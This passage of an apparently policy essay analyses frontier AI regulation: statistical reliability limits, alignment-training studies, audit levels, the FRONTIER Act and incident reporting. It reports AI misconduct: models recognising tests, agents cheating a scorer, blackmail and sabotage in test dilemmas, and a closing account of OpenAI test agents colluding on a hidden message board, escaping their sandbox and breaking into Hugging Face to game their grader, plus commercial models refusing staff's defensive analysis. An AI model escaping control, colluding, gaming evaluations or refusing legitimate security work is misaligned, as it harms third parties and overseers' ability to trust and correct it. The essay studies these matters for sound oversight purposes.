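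Random testing is also unlikely to find a rare failure. If a failure occurs once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of catching it, while a billion public uses on the first day would produce it about 1,000 times. For failures this rare, requiring incident reports after release can reveal more than extra testing beforehand.

### What very high reliability would take

Engineers faced this problem long before large AI models existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how anyone could confirm that software met the strictest safety targets, such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief and updates it on the evidence. Take an observer with no prior view of the failure rate, and a program that has run for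 *t*₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for at least another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. An observer would have to watch a program run perfectly for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving it even odds of lasting another billion. Running 1,000 copies at once would cut that to about 114 years.

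An observer could start out more confident, but would need a reason, and Littlewood and Strigini considered several and found none strong enough. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, an observer with no other information should still give the eleventh a one-in-12 chance of falling short. Backup versions written by separate teams tend to fail together, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the program, which may not match the world. Combining this evidence helps, but does not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

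Finding and fixing faults gives diminishing returns too, because testers tend to find the frequent ones first. In trials of one command and control system, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. A fix can also introduce a new fault.

A popular AI model builds up an enormous record of use within weeks, which gives AI developers an advantage over the aircraft engineers of 1993. But developers replace their models often, and nobody knows how much of an old model's record applies to its successor.

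Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing systems so that safety does not depend on nearly perfect software. They cited British nuclear guidance that barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. The same reasoning supports limiting what an AI model can reach, requiring human approval for dangerous actions and having a separate way to stop the model. An emergency power could be one such safeguard, provided officials learn of the danger in time.

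### Certifying a failure rate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) are more hopeful about statistical guarantees. They complain that AI laws, including the EU AI Act, require developers to keep risk acceptable without specifying an acceptable failure rate. In their proposal, a public authority sets the maximum failure rate and the range of conditions in which a system must meet it. The developer then tests the system with a statistical method that needs no access to its internal workings. Anyone could challenge the resulting certificate by repeating the test.

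For a system that recognises objects in pictures, the tester starts with a picture it classifies correctly, such as one of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies by adding glare or noise. For each copy, the tester records the system's confidence in the wrong answer it rates most likely. If these scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, the tester can use the curve to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so in the sample. Averaging these estimates over many pictures gives a failure rate for the whole category. The tester then adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average is likely to differ from the true average.

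Assuming a bell curve lets the tester estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the sample, but this assumption is the method's weakest point, because scores can look normal in the middle of the range while the tail, where the failures are, is much fatter than the curve predicts. Levy and Perl report that language models often fail the check for a bell curve when the alterations are typing errors, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds. In one such case the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact figures. That error is small for a failure rate of around 6%, but far too large to distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in a billion.

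The margin of error is also a problem. The case study is an emergency braking system for cars, with a target of one failure in a billion hours. Under the usual form of Hoeffding's inequality, reducing the margin to one in a billion at 99% confidence would require more than 2 quintillion sampled pictures. The case study describes the procedure but reports no measured failure rate.

The call for publicly set failure rates is stronger than the method. Levy and Perl compare these rates to speed limits, where society accepts some accidents in return for mobility, and want governments to open a public debate on the equivalent for AI. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, IVOs would propose their own metrics, so a private assessor's method could determine how much risk the public bears. A publicly set rate would suit failures that people can count, such as missed cases of sepsis. Legislators could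 also set one for catastrophes, but developers could not prove by testing that they had met it.

Aviation is a weaker precedent for numerical safety targets than it looks. Regulators set a one-in-a-billion target for critical aircraft functions, but Littlewood and Strigini quote certification guidance that set no numerical error rates for software because no available method could verify them with enough confidence. The certifiers relied on good practice and documentation instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, also recognises that such reliability is very difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

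### What breaks the calculation

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Both assumptions often fail. If evaluators reword each of 1,000 scenarios 3,000 times, they have 3 million trials, but all the versions of a scenario may succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the test is only as informative as 1,000 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3% rather than one in a million.

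A test can mislead if it doesn't represent the situations a model will meet in use. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) compares AI tests with car crash tests. A car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, because physics links the speed of a crash to its force. No comparable theory links a language model's answers in a test to its answers elsewhere. The paper gives the example of a talking toy that refuses every dangerous request in a test. If all those requests contained the word "help", the toy might be reacting only to that word, and could answer a dangerous request that doesn't contain it.

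A random sample of real requests can support an upper limit on how often a model fails on similar requests, even if nobody understands the model. Stanovsky and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that nobody can know whether a benchmark (a standard test) of any size indicates future behaviour. But the limit stops applying when the users, tools or tasks change. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who used to work at an engineering firm, draws this distinction in the discussion of *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* His example is a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but can still fail in cold rain. He thinks engineers can extrapolate to new conditions only if they deeply understand how a system works, and that AI researchers are nowhere near that.

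Adversaries also invalidate the calculation, because they do not choose their requests at random. If one request in a million makes a model misbehave, an attacker can search for that request and use it repeatedly. Evaluators can hire people to attack a model and report how much effort a successful attack took, which is useful but is not a probability. Levy and Perl's certificate excludes deliberate attacks. That would be a large omission for catastrophic risk, since the FRONTIER Act's list of incidents includes a model helping someone with a weapon.

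Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Neel Nanda, who researches interpretability (the internal workings of models), describes an example in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic's misalignment tests found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had recognised that they were tests, so the results don't show whether it would behave as well in real use. More tests of the same kind cannot settle this, since they measure only how the model behaves in situations that look like tests.

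Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, accepts that no finite set of tests can fully assure the safety of a general-purpose system. He compares such tests to clinical trials, which cannot cover every kind of patient but still make claims about drugs more reliable. This seems the right standard for a routine duty to test. Testing can expose false claims and catch common failures, but evaluators could not meet a legal requirement to certify the absence of catastrophe.

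### Alignment research in 2026

Developers can also try to train bad behaviour out of a model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied whether AI agents could do this research themselves. They chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt had about half an hour of training on one processor, and the search could last 48 hours. A method had to improve results on three to five benchmarks without significantly damaging the model's general abilities. The researchers hid one more benchmark from the agents.

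For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But the improvements were partial. In a set of runs on sycophancy, the full system closed 23% to 29% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

The agents also beat 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which the humans had proposed methods. The comparison was uneven, because the humans had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. The monitoring system caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score.

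In a study closer to commercial practice, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Within about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

These results depend on having a way to measure the failure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some new or rare failures have no benchmark, which leaves the agents without a score to improve. Automated research could therefore make it much cheaper to comply with routine duties about known failures, but it would do less about the unforeseen dangers for which governments want emergency powers.

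A better test score can also be misleading. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used fictional dilemmas in which an older Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4, could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of cases. They tried several kinds of training data:

| Training data | Misbehaviour in the test |
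|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that show better ethical reasoning | 3% |
| The same approach with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | about 1% |

The advice conversations achieved this with one twenty-eighth of the data used by the approach in the row above, although they looked much less like the test. They also gave the best overall result on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Training directly on cases like the test lowered the test score but did not reduce misalignment in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. In another experiment, they trained a model on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about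 Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

Other researchers have had less success getting good behaviour to carry over to new situations. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about misaligned AI, which made it behave worse in situations close to those in the documents. The effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, models trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same as models trained on documents about misaligned AI. Kutasov and colleagues, however, found that the benefits of their documents survived later training. The two companies' results may differ because their models and documents did. A law prescribing any of these training methods would be premature while the evidence conflicts.

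### Can a state require alignment research?

Policy proposals rarely mention alignment directly. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 proposed measures from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025, including SB 1047 and a draft European code of practice. Nine, about 1%, concerned model alignment, and they came from only five documents. Testing and auditing accounted for 127. These counts partly reflect how finely each document divides its advice, since two government documents supplied 373 of the measures, and a single line about alignment could represent years of work. But if policymakers prefer measures that an inspector can check, one would expect this imbalance.

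A legislature that wanted more alignment research could require developers to spend a fixed share of their research budget on it. Companies could then relabel existing work as alignment research, and the boundary is unclear because some work, such as training a chatbot not to invent facts, makes a product both safer and easier to sell. The legislature could instead require a result, such as a maximum failure rate on a deception test. Relabelling would be less help here, but a developer could train the model on cases like the test and pass even if the model still deceived people in other situations. Regulators could make this harder by keeping some tests secret and changing them regularly, but no law can require somebody to discover a training method that works in every new situation.

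A more modest rule would require developers to disclose which alignment failures they tested for, what they found and how closely the training data resembled the tests. Without the last item, an outsider cannot tell whether training fixed a failure broadly or only in cases similar to the training data. Regulators would not have to choose a training method, and the rule would be consistent with Casper and colleagues' argument for process rules that generate evidence.

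Governments can also fund research that companies have little reason to do or publish. Detecting misalignment is a good candidate, because better detection could provide the foundation for regulation, as the essay *Returning to ARC* suggests. Replication is another candidate. In a pilot review of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample was small and he coded it alone, but even the upper bound of his confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check is only 28%. Public money could pay for a lot of this work, since Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour in model fees for each automated researcher, compared with $150 an hour for each human. Outside researchers would still need access to the developers' most capable models, which funding alone does not provide.

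A government could also reward alignment work, perhaps by auditing developers with good results less often or favouring them when it buys AI systems. Rewarding clean test scores would give developers a reason to choose easy tests and leave failures unreported. Rewarding them for finding new failures and publishing tests that others can use would be safer, because researchers could then start working on problems that have no benchmark yet.

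## Audits, safety frameworks and who checks them

Testing cannot rule out a rare catastrophe, so the newer laws concentrate on how a developer manages its risks, starting with a safety framework that the developer writes itself. Outsiders can audit compliance with the framework or assess whether the developer's practices are adequate. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, compares auditing compliance to checking whether a student has answered an essay question, which a professor can see at a glance. He compares assessing adequacy to judging the student's argument, which takes much longer.

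### A promise kept and still too weak

Suppose a developer's framework contains one safeguard against biological weapons. Before each release, an employee asks the model 20 questions about dangerous pathogens, and the company releases the model if it refuses all 20. The company does this every time and keeps good records, so it passes a compliance audit.

A test in which an employee asks a model 20 questions and it refuses them all would fail any serious adequacy assessment. Even if the questions were a random sample of what users ask, 20 refusals would show with 95% confidence only that the model answers fewer than about 14% of such questions. The employee also never rewords a question after a refusal, which is probably the first thing an attacker would try.

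Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices in cursory and general terms. He sees no realistic way for California to demand more under that law. A compliance audit would not help much, because a vague framework contains few promises a company could break.

A company that promises monthly tests but runs them every six weeks has broken its framework, even if its tests are the best in the industry. If outsiders check only compliance, developers have a reason to promise less.

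### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would use both kinds of check, but adequacy assessments only for the biggest companies. Companies in each tier would also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report on each new model; incident reports |
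| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | A published framework, a yearly compliance audit and registration |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Continuing assessment by an IVO |

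A developer would have to publish the report on a new model by the time it releases the model. The report would cover the model's intended uses and restrictions, the results of any catastrophic risk assessments and outsiders' role in them. The developer could redact trade secrets and security details, but would have to explain each redaction and send the unredacted version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

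Large developers would also need a framework covering all their frontier models, including those used only internally. It would have to explain how they set risk thresholds, protect model weights and decide whether to release a model. Every year an outside auditor would check whether the developer had "substantially complied". Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. Within 30 days the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

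IVOs would check the very large developers and have stronger access rights than compliance auditors. Both could access the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. But a developer could make a compliance auditor read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking, while any security rules for an IVO would have to be narrowly tailored. The IVO would also have to record any material limit on its access in its report.

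An IVO would report at least every six months, to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it planned to address any weaknesses, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether the plan was adequate. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to report it within a week. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce.

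To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan setting out its methods and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. An IVO could lose its licence if it stopped being independent, departed seriously from its plan or let its methods become obsolete.

Most breaches of these duties would carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. A breach that lasted a year could therefore cost up to $365 million. That is more than a fifth of annual revenue for a company that only just qualified as very large, with average revenue of about $1.7 billion a year.

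However, the bill has no penalty for failing the adequacy assessment. A developer could be fined for refusing to hire an IVO, blocking its access or ignoring its report, but one that replied on time and then did little would not clearly have broken the law. Bullock noticed this problem in the June draft, and the July bill fixes only part of it. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but Bullock warns that courts have become sceptical of agencies that read broad powers into general wording. Publication might still shame a company into acting, and if the danger were imminent, the threat of an emergency order might also push it to act.

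King points out two gaps in the thresholds. First, a company must meet both the revenue and spending tests, so a start-up that had spent $12 billion but sold nothing would not count as very large, or even as large, and would escape the yearly audit as well. Second, the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, although better training methods might soon produce dangerous models with less computation. King's proposed changes seem easy to make. A company would qualify on either test, and the Under Secretary could move the computing threshold in either direction.

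### California, New York and Europe

SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely on published frameworks but leave outside audits optional. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how a company can meet the broadly worded duties in the EU AI Act. A company that does not sign the code still has to comply with the Act.

| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | SB 53 and RAISE | EU code and AI Act |
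|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations, plus smaller models that the EU's AI Office designates |
| Company size for the main duties | $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending over three years | $500 million in yearly revenue | No minimum |
| Outside check | Yearly compliance audit; IVO for the very largest | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used one | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
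| Access for outsiders | Records, staff and systems | No right of access for auditors | The AI Office can demand access to a model in order to evaluate it |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation per day for breaching routine duties; $10 million per violation per day for violating an emergency order | SB 53: $1 million per violation; RAISE: $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None in the code; under the Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

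CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above the American computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen between that and the European threshold of 10²⁵. On those estimates, the European threshold covered about six times as many models.

The European code also covers more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. But two exceptions weaken its requirement for outside evaluation. A company can skip the evaluation if it cannot find suitable experts, or if its model is similar to one already considered safe. Companies could routinely use the first exception if few experts are available, and they have little reason to look hard for them.

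Illinois's SB 315, the state law that makes outside audits compulsory, requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and to follow generally accepted standards. Bullock thinks the audit provisions are well designed, but the law gives no state agency explicit authority to write detailed rules, and frontier AI has few accepted standards for auditors to follow.

### What an audit can establish

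An "audit" can mean anything from a few weeks of testing to years of inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four levels of assurance so that readers know how far to trust a result.

| Level | What auditors can see | Duration | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Several versions of a model through its ordinary interface, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 |
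| 2. Moderate | Parts of the model's internal workings, unredacted safety documents, samples of training logs, staff in several departments | Months | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Every model, process and relevant employee, with continuous monitoring | Years | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records from the hardware and unannounced inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year |

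At level 1, auditors mostly rely on what the company tells them. They can find a dangerous ability that shows up in standard tests, but they cannot tell whether staff follow the written procedures. At level 2, they repeat some of the company's own tests and interview employees, so they can catch sloppy work and selective reporting but would probably still miss deliberate fraud. Level 3 would expose most concealment. Level 4, which borrows from arms control verification, is meant to work even against a company or country that is trying hard to cheat.

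Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They considered level 1 possible already and expected level 2 to become practical in early to mid-2026. They thought that, with heavy investment, level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 late that year. They call their cost figures loose estimates. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain from a law requiring more audits. That is a reason for caution about the recommendations, but the distinctions between the levels are still useful.

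Judged by these levels, a compliance audit under the FRONTIER Act, for example, seems harder than King's comparison with a quick glance at an essay implies. It is meant to find out whether a company's practice matches its documents, which a level 1 audit cannot do. The bill gives auditors enough access for level 2 but does not specify how deeply they must look. A regulation setting a minimum level would prevent a company from buying a three-week review and calling it an audit.

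Even a careful audit can be right about one model and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. The auditors may examine the main public product while the company runs a less restricted version internally. The company may enable a new tool or loosen a filter after the audit. Or the auditors may find that the public service is secure, although a thief could copy the model weights from a poorly protected research server and run them without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company and to attach conditions to their findings, so that a finding expires when the facts behind it change.

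Outside assessments at the end of 2025 fell well short of this. Most evaluators had the same access to a model as any paying customer. They usually examined it once, under a confidential contract. Companies then updated their systems without inviting them back. Few evaluators looked at how a company made decisions. Some depended on the developer for funding, and nearly all needed its goodwill to get access. Brundage and colleagues regard METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks as one of the first audits to reach even level 1.

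### New York City's experience with hiring software

New York City has required audits of some AI tools since July 2023, although these audits concern a common risk rather than a rare catastrophe. Under Local Law 144, employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must obtain a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

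In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 of them, or fewer than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law.

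The published results may also be unrepresentative. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and nearly all published audits reported ratios above that. The tools may be that fair, but an employer with a worse result could also stop using the tool, or decide that the law did not apply to it, and publish nothing.

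Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The FRONTIER Act would avoid the worst of these problems. It would apply to a few very visible companies, which would have to register, and its computing threshold leaves less room for argument than the phrase "substantially assist". Its penalties are far larger than Local Law 144's, which start at no more than $500. But the Comptroller's finding still applies, because an agency will find few violations if it rarely looks for them. Neither study measured whether the audits reduced discrimination, so there is no estimate of how much risk an audit removes, even under Local Law 144.

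### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, the developer hires its own auditor. Bullock expects the Illinois system to start a race to the bottom, with auditors winning business by causing their clients the least trouble. The main restraint would be the fear of a lawsuit after something went wrong. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients for most of their income. An IVO could easily be in the same position, since only a handful of companies are likely to count as very large.

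King replies that IVOs would compete on reputation and that Commerce could revoke their licences for shoddy work. The reputation argument is weak. He says developers would avoid an IVO known for being slow, incompetent or expensive, but a thorough one might well be slow and expensive.

Licensing is a better answer, although Commerce might struggle to tell a lax IVO from a careful one. Suppose that careful assessment keeps the yearly risk of a disaster at 1% and lax assessment lets it rise to 2%. The lax IVO would still have an 82% chance of getting through a decade without a disaster, compared with 90% for the careful one. Commerce would therefore have to check the assessments instead of waiting to see whether disasters occur. The bill lets the Under Secretary order a repeat assessment to test an IVO's findings. This would be most useful if a different IVO did the repeat, which the bill does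 not require.

The bill would also remove most of the threat of lawsuits. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury, and the victim would need clear and convincing evidence. Some protection may be necessary, because a single disaster could bankrupt a small assessor and few would enter the market unprotected. But the bill would leave losing the licence as almost the only penalty for careless work.

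It would help more if developers paid a fee to Commerce, which then assigned each of them an IVO, instead of choosing and paying one themselves. Brundage and colleagues do not propose exactly this, but they want urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, and at level 3 they would require someone other than the audited company to pay. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms.

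### Standards that companies write for themselves

A compliance audit is only as demanding as the framework it checks. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. This improves on SB 53, because the requirements could rule out the 20-question test or a framework as thin as xAI's. For a large developer below the top tier, though, these requirements would be the only outside judgement of what makes a framework adequate. If they were vague, the developer would again be judging the adequacy of its own framework.

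In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Brad Carson, president of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects instead that a developer would still do its own cost-benefit analysis and decide for itself whether to release a dangerous model. An IVO could criticise the decision afterwards, but the bill does not require its approval beforehand. Because reports are due every six months, the first full assessment of a new model might arrive well after the public had started using it.

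Supporters could reply that requiring approval for every release would turn a routine duty into a licensing system for models, with long delays for safe products. A compromise would require a new IVO report before release only when a model crosses a risk threshold in the developer's own framework. Developers might then raise their thresholds, so the Under Secretary would have to regulate the thresholds too.

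### An office and a market that do not exist yet

All of this depends on an Under Secretary whose office the bill creates in a single line of its definitions. The office would have 180 days to write the rules for frameworks, IVOs and deciding when a modified model needs a new report. It would then license the IVOs and read the incident reports. The bill authorises no money for this, and the fees it allows would cover only the cost of registering developers. The June draft gave similar work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing federal body that evaluates AI models. King notes that the draft authorised $100 million a year through 2029.

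Bullock defends starting anyway because governments need years to build the capacity to regulate AI, as he and Winter also argue in *Radical Optionality*. Even if the office began badly, a better one could later use its legal powers. But he was writing about the June draft, and his argument is less persuasive without that draft's funding. An underfunded office might approve weak IVOs because it lacked the staff to examine them, and those IVOs would then be hard to remove.

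The IVOs do not exist yet either. The bill allows for this by giving very large developers a year to hire one, starting when Commerce first licenses an IVO with room for a client. If Commerce took the full 180 days to write its rules and licensed such an IVO the same day, the deadline would still fall about 18 months after the bill became law. ARI expects the market to take years to develop. Demand from some of the world's richest companies should attract applicants, and IVOs could subcontract specialised work to existing evaluators. But nothing in the bill would force the process to start, so if no IVO qualified, no adequacy assessment would ever be due.

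### When federal law replaces state law

The delay matters because the July text would also limit states, and those limits have no waiting period. States could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general laws such as those against fraud.

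The meaning of "new" is unclear. King reads the clause as covering new state laws, which might leave SB 53 in force. But the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the clause is aimed at statutes like SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315. If that is right, California could lose the power to enforce its framework requirement on the day the bill became law, while the federal requirement would not begin for another year. The bill could therefore reduce routine oversight before increasing it. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty began.

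Industry groups want a single national standard because conflicting state rules are expensive to follow. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel in December that the costs fall particularly heavily on smaller businesses. The burden on smaller businesses is a better argument for uniform rules on ordinary AI products than for this clause, since the main duties in the state frontier laws apply only to large developers. On the same panel, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to even a three-year limit on state laws, calling three years "a lifetime in AI". The July bill has no such time limit, though the June draft did.

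Trahan's rewrite would largely meet these objections by making the federal rules a floor, so that they would override only weaker state laws. According to Lau and colleagues, it would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

A federal floor brings back some of the variation that companies dislike, and somebody has to decide which laws are "more protective". Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises this question. If a state required audits of smaller developers but gave auditors less access than federal law does, its law would protect the public better against some companies and worse against others. Unless the federal statute said whether to compare whole laws or individual duties, a court would have to choose.

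## Incidents and near misses as evidence

A safety framework can guard only against failures somebody has thought of, and an auditor checking it is unlikely to look for others. Catastrophes are too rare for people to learn much from them about how they start, but near misses are fairly common. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the evaluator METR has documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports the California attorney general's claim that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

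Near misses should interest both sides of the dispute. Kasirzadeh and others want rules about failures that engineers can observe, which include near misses. For people who worry mainly about catastrophe, near misses may be the best evidence available before one happens.

### When fixing small failures prevents large ones

The number of near misses is less informative than it looks. Suppose 80 happen in a year, none becomes a disaster, and each had the same independent chance of becoming one. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that this chance is below 3/80, or about 4%. But 4% of 80 is about three, so the record is compatible with an average of three disasters a year. With 800 near misses, the upper limit on the chance would fall to about 0.4%, but the record would still be compatible with an average of three disasters a year.

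Investigators learn more by recording how far each failure went. If 80 agents a year escaped from their test environments and a tenth of them broke into another company's systems, there would be eight break-ins a year. If one break-in in 400 led to a catastrophe, the yearly risk would be 2%. The first two figures could come from records. The one-in-400 figure is a guess, but it is easier to argue about that one step than about the overall probability of catastrophe.

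Fixing small failures makes catastrophes less likely if some catastrophes would begin with the same failures and the fix also works in those dangerous cases. Let *s* be the share of catastrophic risk that begins with a given failure, and *f* the share of those dangerous cases that the fix prevents. The share of the total risk that the fix removes, *r* in the break-even formula, is then

*r* = *sf*

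Suppose half of the catastrophic risk begins with an agent escaping, and better isolation stops 40% of all escapes. If it also stops 40% of the dangerous ones, *r* is 20%, and the $200 million rule breaks even at a yearly risk of 1%, as in the earlier worked case. If it stops only 2% of the dangerous ones, because the most capable agents get around it, the incident count still falls by 40%, but *r* is 1% and the same rule needs a yearly risk of 20% to break even.

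Some catastrophes are not preceded by smaller incidents of this kind. A person can use a model to design a pathogen without any agent escaping, so fewer escapes would not make that attack less likely. A fix can also remove the warning without removing the cause, as Kutasov and colleagues found when they trained a model on cases like their test.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented near miss so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and ran them in an environment it intended to keep off the internet. Two models took part in the attack that followed. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sold to the public. The other, an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, did most of the damage.

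In the technical report it published on 26 August, OpenAI traces the trouble back to May.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training, unable to finish their tasks, start leaving one another notes on an internal server. Some reach the internet, and an internal team notices an example |
| 26–27 June | Agents under test take control of the server. A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
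| 5 July | After the server fails under the load, staff discover the takeover and shut the server down |
| 7 July | Testing resumes on a rebuilt server |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose model was behind it |
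| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI also brought in outside investigators. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, although OpenAI had meant each to work alone. About 700 of them joined the attack. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

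Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents looked for a way to fool the software that scored them, and Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that software worked. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, but as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

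Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, which took place over a weekend. The agents had obtained credentials and a limited set of internal data, but the company found no sign that they had altered the public models and datasets it hosts, which many other organisations download. When staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked much of the work, so staff switched to an openly available Chinese model. Fortune (2026) identified the models that had refused as Anthropic's.

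Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, but activity had already dropped. Many of the test runs had ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why.

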